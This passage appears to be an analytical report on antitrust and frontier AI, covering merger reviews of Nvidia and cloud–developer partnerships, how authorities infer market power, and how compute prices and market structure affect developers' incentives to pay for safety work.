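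The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia's deal with Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Nvidia could, for example, make models on Hugging Face easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's, though it has promised to keep the site open to other chip and cloud suppliers. The relevant market might be sites that host models. Popular models would be easy to post on other sites, but those sites might not attract as many developers.

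By late October the department had not publicly issued a second request, the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review. 鲍 writes in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, another report in Chinese, that officials are also looking beyond this deal and examining whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers that also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. When chips are scarce, getting them sooner can be worth more to a developer than a discount.

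The European Commission's power to review the Hugging Face deal depends on the companies' sales, not the price. At least two of the merging companies must each have EU sales above €250 million, or €100 million under an alternative test with further conditions. A company that gives away much of its service could sell for $12.9 billion and meet neither threshold. The Commission would then need a referral from a member state.

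Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai also fell below the thresholds. Italy's competition authority can call in some deals that are too small for ordinary review, and it used this power before referring the case to the Commission. Shortly before the Commission accepted the referral, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review. Nvidia argues that the Commission should not have accepted Italy's referral, and the EU's General Court is due to rule on December 16, 2026. The companies have already merged, so the ruling matters mainly for later deals. If Nvidia wins, the Commission could find it harder to review purchases of young AI companies with valuable technology and few sales. It might still be able to review a purchase of Hugging Face if the deal were referred by a country such as Germany, which can review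 deals worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations there.

### From the price of compute to safety

A case against a cloud or chip supplier affects developers' safety work mainly through the price and availability of compute. Suppose a remedy cuts the price of an hour on an AI chip from $3 to $2. A safety team with $30 million can buy 15 million hours instead of 10 million and try many more attacks on a model before release. But the training team and rival developers get the same discount. The next models arrive sooner and can do more, so the safety team has more to test and perhaps less time to do it.

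The remedy might not lower the price. Lower fees for moving data would help a retailer with large archives more than a developer that negotiates its own contract for thousands of chips. If factories can't make more chips, an order against Nvidia might change who gets chips without making them cheaper.

If compute does become cheaper, safety can improve or worsen. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who pay for compute and divide their spending between performance and safety. Performance improves a developer's chance of beating its rivals, and safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt all of them. Each developer chooses the division that suits it best given what the others choose. The paper calculates the outcomes numerically under different assumptions, including different levels of the "safety tax", the performance a developer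 gives up to be safe.

When all developers are alike, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely if, and only if, performance grows faster with compute than safety does. A simplified calculation shows why. Let s be the compute that a developer uses for safety and p the compute that it uses for performance, and measure its protection relative to the danger as

R = s^a / p^b

The exponents a and b describe how fast safety and performance grow with compute. If the price of compute doubles and every developer halves the compute it uses for both safety and performance, R is multiplied by 2^(b − a), so it rises when b is larger than a.

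| Assumption | R if the compute price doubles | R if the compute price halves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance grows faster (a = 0.25, b = 0.5) | Up 19% | Down 16% |
| Safety grows faster (a = 0.5, b = 0.25) | Down 16% | Up 19% |

In the full model developers also reconsider how to divide their spending, which the table leaves out.

Nobody has measured these exponents well enough to say which row is closer to reality. Training and running a more capable model takes a great deal of compute, while much safety work has depended on people, such as biologists who test a model by hand. That favors the first row, in which cheap compute is dangerous. If AI agents take over more of the testing and research, extra compute will improve safety more than it used to, and the second row will become more plausible.

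Jensen and colleagues also studied price subsidies for a single developer. A large enough subsidy could make the chance of disaster arbitrarily low. Subsidizing a developer that was much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually helped, but subsidizing one that was only somewhat more concerned often made things worse. Antitrust remedies usually aim to open the market to everyone and rarely work like a subsidy for one careful company, so the result for a general change in price is more relevant.

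The model treats the price of compute as given, but a dominant supplier sets its own prices and can charge each customer differently. The model also assumes that developers bear part of the cost of a disaster. A developer that expected to escape most of that cost would have less reason to spend its savings on safety, no matter how cheap testing became.

### Whether a cloud supplier could impose safety conditions

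A powerful supplier could in principle require its customers to take safety measures. AWS, for example, could rent its largest clusters of chips only to developers that let outside experts test their models before release. Such a condition would work best in a concentrated market, because a developer that refused it would struggle to find another supplier.

The low switching rate that the CMA found describes ordinary cloud customers, so it may overstate AWS's power to require safety testing from AI developers. A frontier developer can plan its next training run with another supplier or build its own data center. If AWS required eight weeks of testing and Google did not, AWS might lose the contract. Nvidia has fewer close rivals, but it sells most of its chips outright and has little control over them afterward, whereas a cloud supplier can cut off a customer that breaks its promise to test.

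A supplier would first have to notice that a customer's safety testing was inadequate. It knows how many chips the customer is using and for how long, which is enough to spot a very large training run. But it may not be able to see what the customer is training, particularly if the customer encrypts its data, and it can't tell from chip usage whether biologists tested the model thoroughly. For that, it would need the developer's test results or an independent auditor.

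A cloud company also has commercial reasons not to impose safety conditions on its customers. It earns more when they train more, and cutting off a large customer could leave a data center full of chips idle. The big three cloud companies also sell AI models, so a rival developer would suspect that a safety condition was an excuse to slow it down. European law allows a dominant company to defend a restriction that is objectively necessary and proportionate. That defense would be much stronger if the supplier held its own models to the same tests and let an independent party judge the results.

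The duties the Commission wants for AWS and Azure would make it easier for customers to leave. For most businesses that is the point of the rules, but it would also weaken any safety condition a developer disliked, because the developer could more easily switch to a cloud provider without it. The effect might be small for frontier developers, which can already bargain with several suppliers. It would be larger for smaller companies that have built their products around one cloud, but they are less likely to be training the most dangerous models.

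## When an investment or partnership makes two firms count as one

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to AI developers, build their own models, and have invested in some of the developers they compete with. An antitrust authority that has defined a market for AI models must therefore decide whether an investor and the developer it funds are one competitor or two. If they count as one, the authority adds their market shares together, and it may be able to review the deal between them as a merger.

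### Stakes, influence and control

A minority stake is a holding of less than half of a company's shares. It may carry no votes, or it may let the holder run the company in practice because thousands of small shareholders own the rest. *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, sets out the three levels of power that UK merger law recognizes. Material influence, the lowest, is the ability to affect a company's policy. De facto control is the ability to decide that policy without a legal right to do so, and legal control normally comes with a majority of the votes. A move to a higher level can count as a new merger. The US Clayton Act also covers purchases of part of a company's stock, so US agencies do not have to prove control, but the act exempts passive investments.

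Influence can also come from a contract. A developer that could buy compute from only one supplier might have to follow that supplier's wishes even if the supplier owned none of its shares. According to the law firm Weil, the UK's CMA explained how it would assess such cases when it examined Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral, and it found that Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral.

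The rule an authority picks can greatly change the number of competitors it counts. Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were the only sellers in a market for AI models, each with 20% of sales. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared percentage shares.

| What makes two companies count as one | Competitors left | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- |
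| Control | Five | 2,000 |
| Material influence, which the CMA found only between Microsoft and OpenAI | Four | 2,800 |
| Any investment made by the end of 2024 | Two: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic | 5,200 |
| Any investment, including Amazon's later one in OpenAI | One | 10,000 |

The last row is absurd, because Google and Microsoft kept competing after Amazon, which had backed Anthropic alongside Google, also invested in Microsoft's partner, OpenAI. An authority that treats every investment as a merger will find monopolies where firms still compete. But if it counts only investments that give control, it will miss any weaker effect that a stake has on competition.

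### What FTC staff found in three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used a power that lets it study business practices without accusing anyone. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), draws on information the companies supplied up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025. Staff neither defined an antitrust market nor assessed whether anyone had broken the law. They wrote that they would also have needed evidence from other companies to judge the effect on competition.

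| Partnership | Publicly reported investment | Developer's reported commitment to buy cloud services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money was due to go back to the investors as payment for computing, an arrangement staff called circular spending. One cloud company noted internally that it risked little because, if its partner failed, it could resell the data-center capacity or keep it for its own use.

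The other terms varied by partnership. The investors received equity and shares of revenue, and some gained the right to be consulted on important decisions or told about them in advance. Several had access to their partners' technology, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. The developers got discounted compute and a route to the investors' business customers. In at least one partnership, the companies could place engineers on each other's teams.

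Staff were concerned that an investor might restrict compute for its partner's rivals, that a developer might find it too hard to change cloud supplier, and that an investor might use confidential information to build competing products. Compute was scarce in 2023, when one cloud company admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.

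The internal documents are mixed evidence on whether the partnerships removed a competitor. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer, which suggests the investment replaced a rival model. Another company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was good enough. If so, the investment helped to create a rival model.

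The report has had little visible legal effect. FTC commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak partly dissented when the agency released it (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*), and Ferguson was the agency's chairman a month later. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) called the report's significance uncertain because the new administration put more weight on American leadership in AI.

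### Three UK decisions without a ruling on competition

The CMA examined the same three partnerships and closed each case because it lacked the power to go further. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the CMA's September 2024 decision, found that the deal was too small. Anthropic's UK sales did not exceed £70 million, and the two companies together did not supply 25% of any kind of product or service in the country. The CMA can apply the 25% test to any description of goods or services, so it does not have to define a market by asking what a hypothetical monopolist could do. Since the deal met neither test, the CMA did not decide whether Amazon had material influence. Amazon's investment converted into non-voting shares, but Amazon also had the right to advise Anthropic on significant business issues and to hear first about a possible takeover, so that it could make a counteroffer.

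In November 2024 the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic either. TechRepublic's *CMA Clears Alphabet-Anthropic Deal of Competition Risks* reports that the CMA also based its decision on Anthropic's low UK sales. The CMA still regarded the two companies as competitors. In a passage quoted in Silicon UK's *CMA Halts Google Anthropic Investigation*, it called Gemini and Claude two of the leading foundation models and noted that Google also supplied Anthropic with compute.

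The Microsoft case was harder. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning Microsoft, and took him back four days later. The CMA suspected that Microsoft had helped to secure his return and might now control the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but not control. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence since 2019, so there was no new move to a higher level of control for the CMA to review, and the time limit for reviewing the 2019 move had passed. The CMA had not investigated in 2019 because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK.

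The CMA added that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. It had worried, for example, that Microsoft might keep OpenAI's models from rival cloud and office-software companies.

In January 2025, during the investigation, Microsoft gave up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute. The CMA cited OpenAI's lower reliance on Microsoft as a reason for finding that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Microsoft had already left its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, a move that Reuters linked to antitrust scrutiny.

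### Looser exclusivity and more ties by 2026

Under the January 2025 terms, Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing capacity, and OpenAI's API still had to run on Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

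Other companies have since formed ties with the two developers. Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC study, writes that OpenAI has signed a cloud deal with Amazon and that Amazon has agreed to invest billions in OpenAI, which gives Amazon an interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and in xAI, the maker of Grok. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to a $45 billion compute deal with SpaceX, which owns xAI.

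### The ChatGPT subscribers' suit

A private lawsuit also challenged exclusive compute supply. In October 2025, a group of ChatGPT Plus subscribers sued Microsoft in federal court in California. Their complaint, *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), alleged that Microsoft and OpenAI compete in a "Consumer Generative AI Market". The subscribers argued that Microsoft had used its control of OpenAI's compute to restrict the supply of ChatGPT and keep its price high, sometimes at 100 to 200 times rivals' prices per token. The per-token comparison fits the subscribers awkwardly because they pay a flat monthly fee. They sought triple damages and the sale or separation of Microsoft's generative AI business, according to Mealey's *Microsoft Accused Of Harming Competition With OpenAI Partnership* (2025).

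US law treats a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as a single actor that cannot conspire with itself. A claim that Microsoft and OpenAI made a harmful agreement as rivals can therefore succeed only if they count as two firms. The CMA's case had instead depended on the possibility that Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI.

Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that in September 2026 the judge refused to send the dispute to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim. Law360's summary does not give the grounds for the dismissal, so market definition may or may not have played a part. Microsoft's reported arguments were mostly about other issues. MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* (2025) quotes its objection that the theory made "no economic sense". At a hearing in April 2026, according to MLex, Microsoft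 called the injury to the subscribers, who had paid OpenAI rather than Microsoft, indirect and speculative. If the judge accepted that argument, the claim would have failed under any market definition.

### Division of labor or weaker rivalry

The law professor Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers most likely divide labor efficiently. Cloud companies have capital and data centers, developers know how to build models, and a partnership lets a start-up enter without billions of dollars of its own. Developers usually work with several cloud companies, so no single investor can easily shut out the others. Barnett also points to Nokia and BlackBerry, which once seemed unbeatable in mobile phones but lost their lead within a few years. He sees little basis for antitrust intervention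 at this stage.

Jing thinks less obvious investments may weaken the visible competition between chatbots. Nvidia could send scarce chips to the developers it partly owns, and SpaceX might compete less hard with Anthropic if Anthropic is a valuable customer. She acknowledges that no public evidence shows Nvidia favoring the developers it has invested in, but claims that its duty to shareholders would require it to. That claim is too strong, because directors have wide discretion over such choices, and developers left short of Nvidia's chips would have good reason to buy or design others.

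The end of Microsoft's exclusivity supports Barnett, since OpenAI found other suppliers without a court order. His point about multiple partners addresses the fear that an investor will shut out its rivals, but it does less to address Jing's worry about the incentive to compete. A developer with five partners has five companies that profit from its success, and some of them sell competing models.

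A calculation with invented figures shows how large that effect might be. Suppose a cloud company sells its own chatbot and owns 20% of a rival developer. If the cloud company launches its next model two months early, it will win 100,000 subscribers, 40,000 of them from that rival. Each subscriber brings $60 a year in profit to whichever company serves them.

| The cloud company's tie to the developer | Yearly gain from launching early |
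| --- | --- |
| None | $6 million |
| A 20% stake | $5.52 million |
| A 20% stake, and $20 a year in profit from the compute behind each of the developer's subscribers | $4.72 million |

The stake alone lowers the gain by 8%, the size of the stake times the fraction of new subscribers who come from the developer (0.20 × 0.40). Lost compute sales bring the reduction to 21%. A supply contract can therefore weaken competition more than a stake, which supports Jing's concern about SpaceX. But when chips are scarce, the cloud company can rent the freed capacity to someone else and lose little or nothing on compute.

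### Pressure to wait and pressure to launch

If shared ownership reduces the pressure to launch first, developers could test their models for longer without losing as many customers. In the example, though, only the investor has less reason to hurry, because the developer receives none of the investor's profits and gains as much as before from launching first. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic at the time of the FTC study, so they could not have voted for a slower release.

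Common ownership, in which one investor holds stakes in several competitors, could in theory have a stronger effect. An investor with equal stakes in OpenAI and xAI would gain little when a subscriber moved from one to the other, and it might prefer that both spend less trying to overtake each other. But Nvidia, which has invested in both, also sells the chips they use and earns more when they train larger models. Amazon has a similar reason to welcome heavy spending on compute by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

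Some contract terms directly affect release dates. One cloud company told the FTC that its "core ask" was to receive new models at the same time as another seller. At least one partnership effectively barred the developer from releasing a model on its own before the model was on the partner's cloud. Such a clause rules out one cautious approach, in which a developer offers a new model only through its own service for a month while its staff watch for misuse. It leaves the launch date open, though, and could delay a launch if the cloud company was not ready.

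Commitments to spend money on compute favor the kinds of safety work that run on chips. Anthropic's 2023 agreement with Amazon reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years, an average of about $67 million a month. A developer that postpones a launch must still meet such a commitment while it waits for the revenue. But it can presumably use the compute for safety tests, so automated testing may cost it little extra. Paying biologists would be an added expense, because the committed money can't be used for that.

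OpenAI's governance terms gave it some protection from impatient investors. When the CMA decided its case in March 2025, Microsoft had no right to appoint a director, OpenAI's nonprofit parent controlled daily management, and any profit above a cap went to the nonprofit. A cap can reduce an investor's appetite for risky launches, because the investor gains nothing from profits beyond it. But Microsoft's cap was reportedly $92 billion and OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about $3.5 billion, so the cap was probably too high to matter. Altman's return within four days of the board firing him also suggests that a board with full legal authority can have much less freedom in practice.

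Antitrust scrutiny can remove an investor's influence whether it helps or harms safety. An observer from Microsoft could have pressed OpenAI's board to launch sooner, or warned it about a fault that would embarrass both companies. When Microsoft gave up the observer seat, a company spokesperson promised regular meetings with stakeholders, partly to strengthen collaboration on safety and security. Microsoft could give the same warning at those meetings, but a promise to hold them gives it less influence than an observer seat on the board.

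Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also limit what OpenAI could achieve by slowing down alone. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the people, compute, data and rights to continue the work itself. The license excluded some technology, including any related to artificial general intelligence, so Microsoft might not have been able to continue all of it. But a pause by OpenAI would not have stopped Microsoft, even if an authority had counted the two companies as one competitor.

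## How market power is inferred once a market is drawn

Once an authority has decided which products compete and which companies to treat as one, it must determine whether any of them has market power. The number of sellers is only partial evidence. Two developers with nearly identical models and spare computing capacity might undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of running the models, a pattern economists call Bertrand competition. A dozen developers whose customers never compare prices might hardly compete at all. A developer that competes hard for new customers may still be able to overcharge a hospital that would need a year to replace its model.

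A small number of sellers or weak rivalry is a reason to suspect market power, but neither proves that a firm can control price or quality. US courts accept direct evidence of that control from the firm's prices and conduct. They also infer it from a large market share and barriers that keep new rivals out.

### Direct evidence

The clearest direct evidence of market power is a price that a firm keeps well above the competitive level without losing too many customers. Such evidence is rare, partly because nobody can observe what the price would be with more competition. Shutting out rivals also counts, since the Supreme Court described monopoly power in the cellophane case as the power to control prices or exclude competition. If a chatbot developer kept a better rival off nearly every phone for years, that would be strong evidence. An exclusive deal with one phone maker would be weaker evidence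 if users could easily install the rival themselves.

The FTC tried to prove Meta's market power directly and failed. It argued that Meta had long earned more than its cost of capital, the return that investors require. Judge Boasberg answered that high profits can also come from good management or a risky investment that paid off, and that the agency had not shown Meta to be more profitable than other successful technology firms. Meta's projected returns had also risen as its apps moved away from friends' posts, the part of the business where the FTC alleged a monopoly.

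The FTC also argued that showing more ads on a free app amounts to raising its price. Boasberg found that Meta's apps had improved overall and that their ads had become more relevant. Fewer than 0.01% of users had accepted Meta's European offer of an ad-free version for €5.99 a month on the web or €7.99 in the apps. A plaintiff who accused an AI developer of lowering safety would face a similar difficulty, because a new model can be riskier than the old one but much better at writing code.

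Anthropic's accounts show how little profit figures reveal about an AI developer's market power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that revenue grew 14-fold in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The company reported a loss of $80 billion, mostly because notes that investors could convert into shares had risen in value. Without that and other items, such as staff share awards, it made an operating profit of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. The reported loss is no evidence of weak market power, since it came mainly from the company becoming more valuable. A 10% margin after research spending isn't strong evidence either way.

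The trend in what Anthropic earns relative to its computing costs is more informative. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned more than $2. A plaintiff could cite this as evidence of growing power over price. Anthropic could reply that its models had become cheaper to run or that it was using its chips more fully. To decide between these explanations, a court would need to know what customers paid for comparable work over the period.

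### Market shares and merger thresholds

Courts usually want a market share of at least 60% before they infer monopoly power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025). In the Meta case, Judge Boasberg cited a precedent under which a share below 50% is too low by any accepted standard.

The choice of what to count can change market shares as much as the choice of market boundary. Boasberg used the time people spent on each app. Counting visits to AI websites would favor free chatbots. Measuring revenue would miss companies' use of open-weight models on their own chips, and so overstate the share of closed developers. Counting tokens would include that use if anyone could collect the data, but it would give a token used for a dinner recipe the same weight as one used to design a drug.

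Merger cases require much less concentration. The Department of Justice's 2023 *Guideline 1* classifies a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. When firms with shares of *a* and *b* merge, the HHI rises by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. The companies can rebut the presumption, but they need stronger evidence the further the figures are above the thresholds.

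The 2010 guidelines were more lenient, requiring an HHI above 2,500 and a rise of more than 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Suppose two firms with 10% each merge, leaving a market of five firms with 20% each, none of them close to a monopoly share. The HHI rises by 200, to 2,000, which triggers the presumption today but would not have under the 2010 guidelines.

Economists also disagree about how well the thresholds predict harm from mergers. Wohlleben (2025), in *The Structural Presumption*, finds that the change in the HHI alone may be better than the 2023 test at identifying mergers that would lead the merged firm to raise its own prices. The stricter thresholds also don't seem to improve detection of mergers that make it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate.

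### One developer in three markets

Suppose developer A earns $6 billion a year from a frontier model and sells nothing else. B, C and D sell frontier models, cheaper closed models and access to open-weight models. E sells only access to open-weight models. The table shows each developer's hypothetical sales under three market definitions.

| Market | A | B | C | D | E | A's share | HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
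| Frontier models | $6bn | $2bn | $1bn | $1bn | – | 60% | 4,200 |
| All closed models | $6bn | $4.5bn | $3bn | $1.5bn | – | 40% | 3,000 |
| All models, including open-weight | $6bn | $6bn | $6bn | $6bn | $6bn | 20% | 2,000 |

The shares in the first row are 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, so the HHI is 60² + 20² + 10² + 10² = 4,200. The HHI is above the 1,800 threshold in all three markets. A's purchase of D would raise it by 1,200 points in the first market and 800 in each of the others, so the agencies would presume harm whichever market they chose.

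A monopolization case against A would depend heavily on how the market is defined. A's share of the frontier market is just high enough to meet the usual standard, but its shares of the wider markets are too low. Its customers, prices and profits are the same in every row.

The market boundary can also determine the outcome of a merger case when the target is small. If A bought a start-up with $100 million in sales of frontier models, the HHI would rise by about 118 points in the frontier market, 53 in the market for closed models and 13 in the widest one. Only the first increase is large enough to trigger the presumption.

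Counting partners as one company can have a similar effect. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of foundation models, Korinek and Vipra (2024) cite an estimate that ChatGPT had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 and Microsoft's products, which used OpenAI's models, had 30%. Counted together, the two companies had 69%, which is above the 60% mark, but each had less than half the market alone. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4, although OpenAI still had a significant lead in users and revenue.

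### Rivalry and barriers in 2026

Events in 2026 suggest that even a very successful developer can lose ground quickly. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45% in three months, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company struggled relative to OpenAI and others. Users disliked several of its Opus models, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Moonshot's jump ahead of OpenAI and Google in the October rankings also suggests that leading developers can lose ground quickly.

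Prices have also been under pressure. Korinek and Vipra report that OpenAI cut the cost of producing a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months after releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. SemiAnalysis wrote in August 2026 that open-weight models could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth, and that developers were resetting customers' usage limits. A reset gives subscribers more use for the same fee, which lowers the effective price without changing the list price.

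Open-weight models compete more closely with closed models in some uses than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put them six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity in October 2026, compared with an average of four months in general capability earlier in the year. Developers of closed models may therefore have more power over a security company than over a company that summarizes invoices. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) observed in February that all the open-weight models getting attention over the previous year had come from China. A ban on Chinese models would probably have removed much of the competition from open-weight models, though Amazon's Ergo is now an American alternative.

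Capital is the most obvious barrier to entry. Tully counts $630 billion in Anthropic's contracts for computing services and equipment, of which Anthropic cannot cancel about 70%, or $441 billion. That is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. But Moonshot has shown that a newcomer can build a good model without matching that spending. Serving millions of customers at once takes far more money, so building a rival model may be easier than replacing a large supplier.

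Distribution and switching costs also protect the established companies. Google and Microsoft can put their models into email and office programs that businesses already use, while a rival has to persuade them to buy something extra. Yet the number of customers worth more than $100,000 a year to Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in its October 2026 filing. Large companies are willing to take on a new supplier, although many may have kept their old one or been buying AI for the first time.

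There is better evidence that the leading developers compete strongly than that any one of them has lasting market power. The conclusion could be quite different for a narrower market, such as AI for cyber defense.

### Why frontier models might concentrate

Korinek and Vipra also saw fierce competition in 2024, but they argued that the economics of frontier models favor concentration later. The models have economies of scale because training is a large fixed cost and serving one more customer is cheap. If a model costs $2 billion to train and $40 a year to run for each customer, the average cost per customer is $240 with 10 million customers and $60 with 100 million. The models also have economies of scope because the same model can plan a holiday or find errors in computer code, so a developer does not have to train a new one for each use.

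Rising training costs can also reduce the number of developers that a market can support. Suppose developers together earn $60 billion a year after paying to run their models, and each must spend $10 billion a year on training. The market can support at most six. If training costs triple and earnings only double, the limit falls to four. If earnings grow fivefold instead, it rises to ten.

Recent revenue growth has weakened this part of the argument for now. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had roughly tripled each year, while Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the year to mid-2026. Anthropic took some of that revenue from rivals, so its growth overstates the market's. Even so, demand has probably grown faster than training costs. The paper linked larger companies' absorption of three smaller developers in 2024 to rising costs, but two years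 later Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai were competing close to the frontier.

The advantage of size may also be smaller than Korinek and Vipra expected. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing to earn $11.6 billion. Some of that spending may have paid for training, but the more of it went on serving customers, the less a developer gains from being large. If running the model in the earlier example cost $200 per customer instead of $40, the average cost would be $400 for the smaller developer and $220 for the larger one, a ratio of less than two to one instead of four to one.

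Two feedback loops could still help a leader extend its lead. In the first, a developer uses customer data to improve its models, which then attract more customers. Korinek and Vipra considered this a minor source of quality gains. But *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain a lasting edge by training directly on users' feedback, which the maker of a downloaded model may never receive. It also predicts that open-weight models will take a growing share of repetitive work, partly through specialized versions, which would weaken the economies of scope.

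The second loop is in research, where a developer with a better internal model can build the next one faster and may move further ahead each time. Mowshowitz describes this as Anthropic's core business plan, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. So far, open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier, although *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest in January 2025. These comparisons use released models, so they could miss a growing lead inside a company.

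### What losses and price cuts reveal

Losses and falling prices are consistent with intense ordinary competition between developers, but also with a contest for future monopoly. In ordinary competition, each developer lowers its price to win customers, and the price may fall so close to the cost of running the model that it doesn't cover training. In a contest for monopoly, a developer accepts losses because it expects to raise prices after its rivals leave. If the monopoly will be worth $100 billion and five developers have an equal chance of winning it, each can justify losing up to $20 billion. Customers get cheap AI in both cases, but in the second only until the contest ends.

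Korinek and Vipra think the market for foundation models could develop as digital platforms did, with years of losses followed by monopoly profits for one or a few survivors. They add that network effects are weaker for AI models, because a chatbot does not become much more useful to one person when a friend starts using it too.

An authority could look for internal forecasts that depend on rivals leaving, or for prices below the cost of serving customers. A price rise after a competitor closed would be better evidence, but it would come late. Anthropic's recent results fit neither account neatly, because it made an adjusted operating profit of 11% in the third quarter. Yet investors were expected to value it at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, around 600 times its annualized adjusted profit for the first half of 2026. They must expect enormous profit growth, which could come from a much larger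 market or from a monopoly.

Contracts for computing can also lead a developer to cut prices without trying to drive out rivals. If it can't cancel the contracts, it pays for the chips even when demand falls short, so selling their output cheaply is better than leaving them idle.

### Korinek and Vipra's remedies

Korinek and Vipra recommend acting before the market tips. Their proposals include sharing data and research, making it easier to switch between APIs, and giving authorities stronger powers to stop acquisitions in advance. Customers can already easily try another company's API without a regulator's order. Forcing developers to share their research would be a much larger intervention, and Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that it could create safety risks.

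If a few developers come to dominate, the authors suggest treating them somewhat like electricity companies, with a duty to serve similar customers on similar terms. An earlier version of their paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, also called for regulators to ensure reasonable prices and high standards of quality, including safety.

Both versions warn that competition might push developers to neglect safety. The earlier one adds that concentration may lead developers to give more weight to accidents and misuse. Their cost argument explains why a developer might end up with few rivals, but not why it would spend the extra profit on safety.

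## Which safety benefits a firm has reason to pay for

A developer has a commercial reason to pay for safety work only if it receives some of the benefit. Customers may pay more for a safer model or keep using it longer, but part of the benefit often goes to other developers or to third parties. The number of competitors affects each kind of benefit differently.

| Benefit | Example | Who loses if the developer neglects it |
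| --- | --- | --- |
| Visible safety | A coding agent asks before it deletes files | Customers, who can compare products before they buy |
| Hidden safety | Engineers restrict who can read stored conversations | Customers, who may learn of the neglect only after a leak |
| Industry reputation | Tests prevent an accident that would lead to a ban on all AI agents | Every developer |
| Protection of outsiders | A filter stops a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon | People who neither make nor buy the model |

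The same work can bring several of these benefits. Protecting a model's files from theft, for example, reassures customers and protects people whom thieves might use the model to attack.

### Safety that customers can see

In 1975 the economist Spence showed that a monopolist can choose the wrong level of quality even when every customer can judge it. A monopolist that sells one version at one price can charge for an improvement only what its marginal customers, those closest to giving up the product, will pay for it, but the improvement's value to society depends on how much the average customer values it.

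Suppose a monopolist has a fixed number of customers, *n*. Customer *i* would pay *v(i)* for slightly more safety, which costs the monopolist *k* per customer, and customer *n* is the marginal customer. The monopolist adds safety until *v(n)* = *k*, but the best level for society is where the average of *v(i)* across all *n* customers equals *k*.

Suppose a monopolist sells a model to 600 hospitals and 400 small shops for $100 a month each, and serving each one costs $40. Hospitals would pay up to $110 and shops up to $100. A check against data leaks would cost $10 per customer. It is worth $20 to a hospital and $2 to a shop, or $12.80 on average, so adding it for everyone would benefit society.

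| What the monopolist does | Monthly profit |
| --- | --- |
| Leaves the check out and charges $100 | 1,000 × $60 = $60,000 |
| Adds the check and charges $102, which keeps the shops | 1,000 × $52 = $52,000 |
| Adds the check, charges $130 and loses the shops | 600 × $80 = $48,000 |
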